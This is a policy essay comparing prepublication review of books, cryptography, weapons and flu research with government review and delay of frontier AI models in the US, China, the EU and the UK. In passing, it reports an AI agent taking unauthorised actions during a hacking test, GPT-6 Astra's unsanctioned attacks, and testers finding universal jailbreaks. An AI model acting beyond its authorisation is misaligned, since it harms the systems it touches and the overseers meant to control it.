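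In *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2020), Judge Royce Lamberth of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused on 20 June to block publication of Bolton's book. The publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies, so an order could no longer keep the contents secret. The book went on sale on 23 June, 176 days after Bolton submitted it for review.

### The government's case and Knight's

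Lamberth was otherwise sympathetic to the government. After reading its classified evidence, he found that Bolton had probably disclosed secrets, and he was not surprised that several officials wanted to review such a book more than once. He thought Bolton should have sued over the delay instead of publishing without permission.

Knight argued that Ellis had wrongly reviewed the manuscript as if it were a government document, marking as classified whatever also appeared in classified records. A prepublication reviewer must also find out whether the government has already made the information public, and then help the author reword passages so they don't reveal what remains secret. For example, a secret memo may record the topics of a president's meeting with a foreign leader. If the press secretary has announced those topics, the author may mention them, but under Ellis's approach they would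 still be classified.

The letter is a lawyer's summary, and Knight was defending her own work. She accepted that Ellis might have noticed some passages that needed another look. But the government conceded that Ellis had finished his review before his training, though it said the training did not change his conclusions. Lamberth ruled three months before the letter, without hearing from Knight, so his finding that the book probably contained secrets is weaker than it would be if she had been able to answer the government's evidence.

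Officials may have had a political motive for the delay even if he was right about the secrets. Nobody raised the disputed passages with Knight in the six weeks after she finished her review, which is hard to explain if the aim was to make the book safe to publish. She also says several government lawyers agreed when she suggested the lawsuit was happening because "the most powerful man in the world" wanted it. After she refused to sign a statement supporting the suit, she did not get the permanent NSC post her superiors had led her to expect.

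The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Bolton in September 2020. It dropped the investigation and the lawsuit in June 2021, under President Biden. In October 2025, during Trump's second term, a grand jury indicted Bolton for keeping and sharing national defence information. Those charges concerned diary-like notes he sent to two relatives, not the publication of the book.

### How a review becomes a political delay

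An official can delay a book without rejecting it, which leaves the author with no decision to appeal. For weeks, the White House told Bolton only that the process was continuing, and no binding deadline prevented it from repeating that answer indefinitely.

Vague standards make it easier to justify a second review, because another reader can honestly reach a different result without any political motive. The Army cleared a memoir by Anthony Shaffer, a former reserve officer, with modest changes. Months later the Defense Intelligence Agency consulted other agencies and demanded about 250 cuts, including some to facts that were on Wikipedia. An official with a political motive can use the same procedure by choosing a stricter second reader.

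Delays in review harm authors even when reviewers approve every passage. Edgar accepted cuts he disagreed with because parts of his book would have gone out of date during an appeal. He also expected to need the same reviewers' goodwill for his next manuscript. The number of complaints and lawsuits therefore understates how often authors object to a review.

Bad motives are also difficult to prove in court. The government argued that its good or bad faith was legally irrelevant because Bolton had broken his promise to wait for written permission. If courts accept that argument, an author who publishes without waiting for permission can lose the book's earnings, however badly officials behaved. Knight feared that authors who thought reviews were political would stop submitting their work and would publish real secrets.

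In 2017 the congressional intelligence committees told the director of national intelligence to write a common policy that would produce timely and impartial decisions. None had appeared by March 2022, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published its own plan, *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*. The plan would give agencies three days for texts under 1,500 words, 14 days for texts of up to 10,000 words and 30 days for longer ones. An agency that missed the deadline could not punish the author for failing to complete the review, and a court could order the agency to finish within seven days. Officials would then lose some of their power by waiting, which they do not under the present system.

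### What review protects

Bolton's first draft is good evidence that review is useful. He was an experienced official whose lawyer said he had tried to avoid secrets, and the reviewers still found a great deal to remove. Knight, who had good reason to criticise the White House, did not dispute the need for review.

Most authors also get to publish. Intelligence agencies have cleared hundreds of books by former officials, according to the National Security Archive's *Bolton Book Saga* (2020). Before his eleven-month wait, Goodman usually got his manuscripts back in less than two months. This supports keeping some form of review, but not secret second reviews or open-ended waits. The careful review of Bolton's book, for example, was complete by 28 April.

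### Authors and AI developers

The legal basis for manuscript review doesn't carry over to AI models. Snepp and Bolton received secrets from the government and promised in return to submit what they wrote, whereas AI developers build their own models and have generally made no such promise. The closest parallel is Anthropic's promise of early access to future models. Niemeyer noted that none of the authors claimed to have signed under duress, but Anthropic made its promise just as the government was lifting the export controls.

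A former official's book loses value if public debate moves on while it is under review, and an AI company's model loses value if a rival releases a better one during a delay. The company also has to deal with the same officials at its next release, so it has the same reason as Edgar to accept a delay without complaint.

A manuscript is easier to make safe than a model because a reviewer can point to a specific sentence, and the author can cut it or cite a public source for it. A model has no comparable part to remove, so officials reviewing one have no obvious point at which to stop. A firm time limit therefore matters more for model reviews than for manuscript reviews.

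The government has less need to delay a closed model than a manuscript, because a closed model can be withdrawn after release. Judge Lamberth could not recall a book already in shops around the world, but Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. Open-weight models are as hard to recall as books. Officials also have far fewer frontier models than manuscripts to review, so a backlog would be a less plausible excuse for a long, unexplained delay.

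The 30-day limit on the US government's early access to models is firmer than the targets for manuscripts, but the public still doesn't know who can declare a model's review finished. Knight's office normally had that power over manuscripts, but she could not use it for Bolton's book, the only such case in her experience. A rule could protect companies from the same treatment by requiring one named official to clear each model in writing, and requiring anyone who reopens a review to tell the company at once and give a reason.

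## Review of cryptography, weapons and influenza research before publication

Unlike former officials, most scientists and journalists have not promised to submit their writing for review, so a government that wants them to delay publication has to persuade them or invoke a law. Officials have tried both, in cases involving cryptography research in the late 1970s, the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and bird flu in 2011 and 2012.

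### Cryptography

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish strong methods of encryption, which government agencies had mostly kept to themselves. This worried the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains that the agency feared foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they had. American code machines also stayed in use for decades, and new theory could make them obsolete sooner.

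In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at its symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, not his employer. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and the society went ahead with the symposium.

The next year, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device that he had invented and the university had applied to patent. If he disclosed it, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, set no end date and offered no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, officials cancelled Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

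The NSA also objected in 1980 to research grants for Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that pays for basic research, funded both men anyway. But it required Adleman to wait up to 60 days before releasing any result that might need to be classified, while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated its own. It thought the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

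That year the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's top lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would return it promptly, explaining any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors who took part would not have to follow the advice.

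By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way and had raised concerns about two. Everyone involved accepted the solution in both cases. The scheme therefore placed little burden on researchers, but Wallerstein gives no details of the two papers, so it's hard to tell whether the reviews protected anything important.

Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before officials could react, because journals reviewed papers at the same time as the agency did.

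There seems to be no public count of the papers reviewed under the scheme after 1982, and the reasons it faded are poorly documented. It probably faded because the field grew too large for it. In 1982 cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Companies were already becoming interested. With more authors and more places to publish, a scheme that relied on goodwill would have covered a smaller share of the papers. By the 1990s the main dispute was over export controls on encryption software.

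### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a freelance journalist, had no security clearance. He had pieced the explanation together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and hoped to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. On 27 February the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

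The department asked the magazine not to publish the technical parts and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It argued that the Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication temporarily on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

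In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Warren accepted that the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes advanced industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He answered the objection that other countries would get it eventually by saying that "time itself may be very important". He also reasoned that a later court could correct the error if he wrongly stopped the article, but nobody could reverse a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed publication and it contributed to one.

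The experts disagreed about how secret the design was. Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist supporting the government, said he didn't believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew it. Theodore Postol, who worked at the government's Argonne laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article.

The lawsuit helped to spread the secret. Scientists at Argonne wrote to a senator that the government's sworn statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it in June. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote another letter describing what he had worked out from public sources. The Madison Press Connection, a local newspaper in Wisconsin, published it on 16 September.

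The government dropped the case the next day or soon after, because an injunction against one magazine no longer kept the information secret. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine published Morland's article in its November issue.

The government had delayed the article by about six months. There is no evidence that the delay slowed any country's weapons programme, and the case probably made matters worse by confirming that Morland was right. He published a correction a month later, using information that had come out during the lawsuit. Hansen's letter gives Postol's view some support, although Hansen's design was not as good as Morland's.

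### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in experiments. Yoshihiro Kawaoka had led similar work at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed between people. The experiments indicated that it might be able to start a pandemic. Critics feared that somebody would use the results to make a weapon, or that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory.

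The two teams submitted papers to Science and Nature, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it advised the journals to publish the main findings but leave out details that would help someone misuse them. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reports that the vote was unanimous and that both journals agreed. Science agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

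In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause experiments that made H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They planned a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization. The board met again in March to consider revised papers and new information, some of it secret, and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

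According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, and thought the results could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority considered Fouchier's paper an immediate danger and doubted that health agencies could make much use of it soon.

The reversal also had a practical reason. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international system for passing the details to the right people and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Anthropic avoided this problem with Project Glasswing by running the programme itself and letting partners use the model without receiving a copy of it.

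Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. On 7 March a Dutch minister wrote that sending the details outside the European Union required an export licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Dutch officials saw the licence as the only tool they had, according to slides from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he intended to publish without one, risking up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

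Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in September 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in mid-2015 because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence, which left nothing to decide (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). The American customer who sued over Fable 5 dropped the case once access returned. A short restriction can easily end before a court decides whether it was legal.

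Kawaoka's paper came out about four and a half months after the board's first advice, and Fouchier's about six months after it. The delay gave the authors time to explain their results better and experts from other countries time to comment, and most of the board was persuaded that the papers were less dangerous than they had seemed. There is little sign that anyone used the delay to prepare a defence, such as a vaccine. Meanwhile, health officials went without information that the majority considered useful.

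The more lasting result was that officials began reviewing such work earlier. In March 2012 the White House told agencies to check for dangerous uses when researchers propose a project. In 2013 the US health department began to require a higher-level review before funding certain experiments with H5N1. These policies applied only to government-funded research, as Epstein points out, so they would be a poor model for AI companies that pay for their own work.

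### Prior restraint in US law

Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech in advance, violates the First Amendment, and the government has to prove otherwise. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court gave the location of troops in wartime as an example of what a government might keep out of print. In 1971 it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. One influential opinion in that case would allow a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation.

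Warren decided that the bomb article met this test. His reasoning is open to doubt, because the damage he feared would have come only if another country spent years building a bomb with the article's help. No higher court reviewed his decision, and other courts don't have to follow it.

A licensing system is also a prior restraint, because people must get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), cinemas needed a state board's approval before showing a film. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide promptly, that a court must be able to review a refusal quickly, and that the government must justify the refusal. Other rulings require clear standards, so that officials can't reject whatever they dislike. These safeguards would have helped Bolton, whose reviewers put off their answer, but he had signed an agreement to wait for written permission.

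In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein used the doctrine against prior restraint to challenge export controls. He wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The government classed encryption software as a munition that needed an export licence, and Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching or publishing his own work. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

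An appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules soon afterwards, and no final ruling on the old rules followed. Later courts may therefore find the panel's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### What is unsettled about AI models

The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a language model's answers count as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the programs used to train a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They doubt it protects a model's weights. Nobody reads billions of numbers to learn another person's ideas, so the weights are more like the machine-readable version of a program. The model's answers may be protected as the user's speech.

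If access to a model involves protected speech, a court would have to decide whether a delay targets what the model can do or the content of its answers. Judges accept restrictions on what software does more readily, and they have upheld limits on programs that break copy protection. Delaying a model because it can break into computers looks like a restriction of this kind. But officials test a model largely by reading its answers, and a rule against answering certain questions looks more like control of content, which courts treat much more strictly. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing system if it has clear standards, quick decisions and court review. Both favour restricting dangerous models, and no court has tested their prediction.

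The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect immediately and gave no technical reason. It would have been hard to defend if a court had applied *Freedman*. Whether Congress has given any agency the power to license models is a separate question.

A government that asked a judge to block a particular model would have to prove that releasing it would cause serious damage at once. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power as nuclear weapons had. The evidence is stronger now, since OpenAI's models have broken into a real company's systems, but it is still difficult to prove that one release would cause such damage if customers can already buy a rival model with similar abilities.

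### Why some authors cooperated

Cryptographers had good reason to distrust the NSA, which had an interest in keeping public codes weak enough to break. The voluntary scheme reduced that problem by letting authors make the final decision on publication and by giving the NSA's appointees only a minority of the seats on the appeal committee.

The editors of The Progressive could see the government's secret evidence only if they accepted security clearances and signed agreements limiting what they could publish. When they asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, his reply was secret and they were not allowed to read it, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. An AI company whose model does badly on a classified test could face the same difficulty, although the 2026 executive order lets officials share their assessments.

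Review was also easier to accept because its scope was narrow. The NSA questioned only two of about 46 papers. Screening can be narrow in biology too, and Holtcamp describes a check of 3,444 progress reports on government-funded research that flagged 2.9% as possibly open to misuse.

Cooperation achieves little if somebody else can publish the same thing. Hansen needed only public sources and spare time to undo the injunction. Secrecy worked better in 1940, when physicists outside Germany agreed to withhold several nuclear papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history cited by Mark and Scher, German scientists made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secret lasted partly because of this mistake, and officials can't count on other researchers making a similar one.

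Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so a hobbyist could not build one from public documents, but rival companies can build similar models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. The US government can ask American companies to wait. It has much less influence over developers in other countries, just as its advice on the flu papers could not determine what a Dutch laboratory was allowed to publish.

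## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom affect release dates

China requires companies to file a generative AI service with the state before they offer it to the public, and officials can delay the launch until they are satisfied. The European Union lets a company release a model without permission but can demand changes afterwards. The United Kingdom tests models only if their developers agree. The US order of June 2026 created a voluntary review, so China is the best working example of a compulsory one.

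### China's filing process

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China but not internal research, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Any such service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rules don't define that phrase, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that officials apply it to every public-facing AI service.

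In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise reconstructed the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company sends the CAC's provincial office its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so that officials or their contractors can test the model. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The national office makes the final decision. An app that only uses a model someone else has filed needs a simpler registration with the provincial office.

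The evidence favours the view that China licenses AI models rather than merely registering them, because officials withhold acceptance of a company's filing until they are content with the model. Pi and colleagues add that a company without a filing may be unable to launch and risks fines, removal from app stores and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. Scholars have disagreed about whether this is licensing because, on paper, filing looks like a duty to inform the government. China's measures refer to an older rule for recommendation algorithms, which lets companies file up to ten working days after launch.

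One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail the process, because it can always adjust the model and try again. But officials can delay a service without ever rejecting it, as US officials did with John Bolton's book. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies are stuck or for how long.

### What the Chinese tests measure

A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets out the tests. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or material that harms the national image. The rest include discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company builds three banks of questions and draws samples from them:

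| Questions | Minimum number in the bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to produce risky answers | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all sensitive questions.

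The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to break into computers or to help someone make a biological weapon, the dangers that most concern American and British testers. A model can also pass while giving bad answers to one question in ten, although an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. Officials may run other tests in private, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern. China's experience shows that a government can make hundreds of companies wait for approval, but it is poor evidence that the approval process detects the abilities for which other governments might delay a frontier model.

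### How long approval takes

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 446 filings in 2025, which brought the total number of filed services to 748 by the end of that year. The CAC thus accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

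Beijing city officials said in February that they had cut the city's average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes compliance advice, estimates three to six months for a company with its own model. The officials had reason to report a short time, and Tech Jacks Solutions gives a general range without data. Both figures are longer than the 30 days of early access in the American order.

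Local governments also want companies to complete the filing that restrains them. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers a subsidy of up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm.

The delay probably falls mainly on a company's first product. After an important update, the standard calls for the company to repeat its own safety assessment, but not to wait for a new official one. DeepSeek first appeared in the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous, and had only two entries by November 2025. This is only weak evidence that established developers can release new versions quickly, because that register is separate from the more demanding list of generative AI services.

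Apple waited much longer. It began releasing Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). The CAC approved the service on 15 July 2026, about 21 months later, as Tolomia reported in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026).

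Apple caused part of this delay because it had no agreement to use Alibaba's model until February 2025, but another 17 months passed after that. iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report in which two people blamed geopolitical uncertainty for the stalled applications. According to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*, Alibaba also had to supply a filter that screens answers in real time, and nobody has said how long that took.

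ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* argues that Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo gained an advantage by selling phones with generative AI while Apple waited. The advantage can't have been decisive, because the same article reports that iPhone shipments in China rose more than 24% in the second quarter of 2026, before the approval. Apple's wait was many times the reported average and came during a trade dispute, which makes it the clearest sign that politics can affect the timing of a Chinese approval.

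### Wider rules and uneven enforcement

China has extended its rules since the standard took effect. From 15 July 2026, providers of services that imitate a human personality must watch for users who become dependent on the service, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The latest filings include one such service and three that run on phones. In November, Apple added a page to its developer website where makers of apps for mainland China can declare that their AI features comply (TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026)).

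Many products seem to escape the process or break the rules after completing it. In July the CAC reported that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the CAC's lists in October. The campaign covered many kinds of violations, so the figure isn't a count of products that lacked a filing.

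### Chinese open-weight models

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, found that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights. China's filing rules regulate services and don't mention publishing weights. But *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, by the compliance firm AppInChina, says that a company needs a full filing to run an open-weight model as a public service in China. China therefore controls its residents' use of AI models more tightly than foreign attackers' ability to download them.

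The Chinese government could stop these open-weight releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests several reasons why it hasn't. Open models have won Chinese companies users, investment and prestige. Officials probably don't fear that dissidents will use them, because the best ones need expensive hardware and the state watches online platforms closely. American developers are also about six months ahead, so officials expect them to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to block a release of its own.

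This last reason depends on officials recognising the danger before a Chinese company publishes a model that poses it, because six months' warning doesn't help once the model is online. Webster reports that American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was well behind the top American models at hacking, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

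Chinese policy may be changing. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, citing Reuters, reports that the Ministry of Commerce has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including open-weight and unreleased ones. Webster still considered the question undecided in August, and Chinese companies have kept publishing strong models since.

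### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Officials can therefore learn of a model before its training ends. This is earlier than under the American framework, in which the government asks for a version close to release.

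The developer must then test the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet these duties. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if they first send an interim version. They don't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

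The Commission's powers apply after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks the same fine. The developer would know the legal basis for the request and the maximum penalty, which OpenAI did not in June.

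An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the law kept the start dates of August 2025 for developers' duties on general-purpose models and August 2026 for the AI Office's powers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

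There appears to be no public case of the AI Office restricting a model, and no well-documented case of these duties delaying a launch. Europe's known delays came from other laws. Apple Intelligence reached the EU in April 2025, about six months after the United States, and Apple blamed the delay on a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023, four months after its first release, while Ireland's privacy regulator asked questions about it.

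Italy went further that spring, when its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and controls. The order resembles the one against Fable 5 in its speed and its effect on customers, but the Italian regulator published its reasons and listed the changes it wanted. This gave OpenAI a way to end the ban and let outsiders judge whether it had served its purpose.

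### Britain's voluntary tests

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. No law requires companies to submit models for testing, and the institute can't order them to delay a release or fix a problem. Its influence therefore depends on what it finds and whether the developer wants to fix it.

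It has had some success on those terms. In 2025 Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak that a simple patch wouldn't have fixed. Tom Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes that work as a collaboration between Anthropic, OpenAI and the British and American testing bodies, in which developers gave the testers deep access to their systems. In 2026 OpenAI tried to block each jailbreak the institute found in GPT-5.6 before releasing the model. These improvements are better documented than any known to have come from the American review.

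The repairs changed the safeguards, though, and no company is publicly known to have moved a release date because of a British result. The institute's finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks came out after the launch, and even if the warning had come earlier, the decision about how to respond would have been OpenAI's.

Neither the government nor the institute appears to publish how long testers get with each model. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on its tests (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Parliament therefore can't easily learn which companies cooperate, or whether a company gave the testers too little time.

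The UK institute warned in July that cheap tests may understate what a model can do, because models often achieve more at hacking when testers spend more on computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Even with plenty of time, a review with a small budget could miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would find.

Testing is also risky. The institute has published a report on an AI agent that took unauthorised actions during a routine hacking test, and on 1 October it described security changes to its test systems and the work still to do (UK AI Security Institute). Each additional government that tests dangerous models needs systems secure enough to contain them.

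eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that, after several such incidents, Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but didn't rule out a law. A legal right to test would help most when a company refuses to cooperate. It might do less to improve the tests themselves, because the institute has benefited from help from willing developers, such as the live view of OpenAI's filters.

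### Allies and access to Mythos

Most frontier models come from American companies, so a decision by the US government can leave other countries without them. The European Commission spent weeks seeking access to Mythos Preview for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Quartz (2026) reported that Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to press Anthropic in person. Anthropic said it needed clearance from the US government before giving a foreign government access.

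OpenAI saw an opportunity, and by 11 May it was in talks to give the European Commission access to one of its own models that could find and exploit software flaws, as LaCasse described in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A restriction on one company can thus bring another company business from foreign governments, even if officials did not intend this.

Anthropic agreed around the end of May to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Commerce Department's order followed on 12 June. The Next Web (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that lost access, but this seems to be wrong about ENISA. On 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic announced the model, the Commission said that the company's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according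 to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

Britain fared no better under the order, despite working closely with American testers. The Next Web reports that the prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The order covered all foreign nationals, so on its face it also kept both models from the British institute, which was good at finding jailbreaks and was one of the few outside bodies that had examined Fable 5's safeguards. Excluding it would have been counterproductive if officials were worried about undiscovered jailbreaks.

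Allies still benefit when American partners repair shared software such as Windows and Linux. But no American partner will look for flaws in the software that a European power company wrote for itself, or in a finance ministry's custom systems. Those organizations get no head start, and they face the same attackers when the model or an equal one becomes available.

The US government had reason to be cautious, since wider access raised the risk of leaks and of misuse by foreign spies. A list of approved foreign organisations could have addressed much of that risk. Lutnick used a list of approved organisations on 26 June, but it mainly covered American companies and agencies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the allied reaction as mixed, with some prominent critics calling the order self-defeating because it pushed allies away.

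In June 2026 the US State Department published a joint statement with what it called AI opportunity partners, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). In July, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither is known to give any country a right to test a model early or to keep its access when another government intervenes. The British and American institutes had agreed to test models together well before the order, but the order still affected Britain.

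### Delay while rivals continue

A delay in one country doesn't stop developers elsewhere from releasing their models. If an American model were delayed for longer than Chinese open-weight models took to match it, attackers would have an equally capable model while ordinary American and allied defenders were still waiting.

That lag partly depends on the delay, however. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of copying its models' abilities on an industrial scale through distillation. If Chinese developers depend on that method, keeping a model from the public also delays when they can start copying it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much time this would add, and it would add little for a developer that could reach the same result alone.

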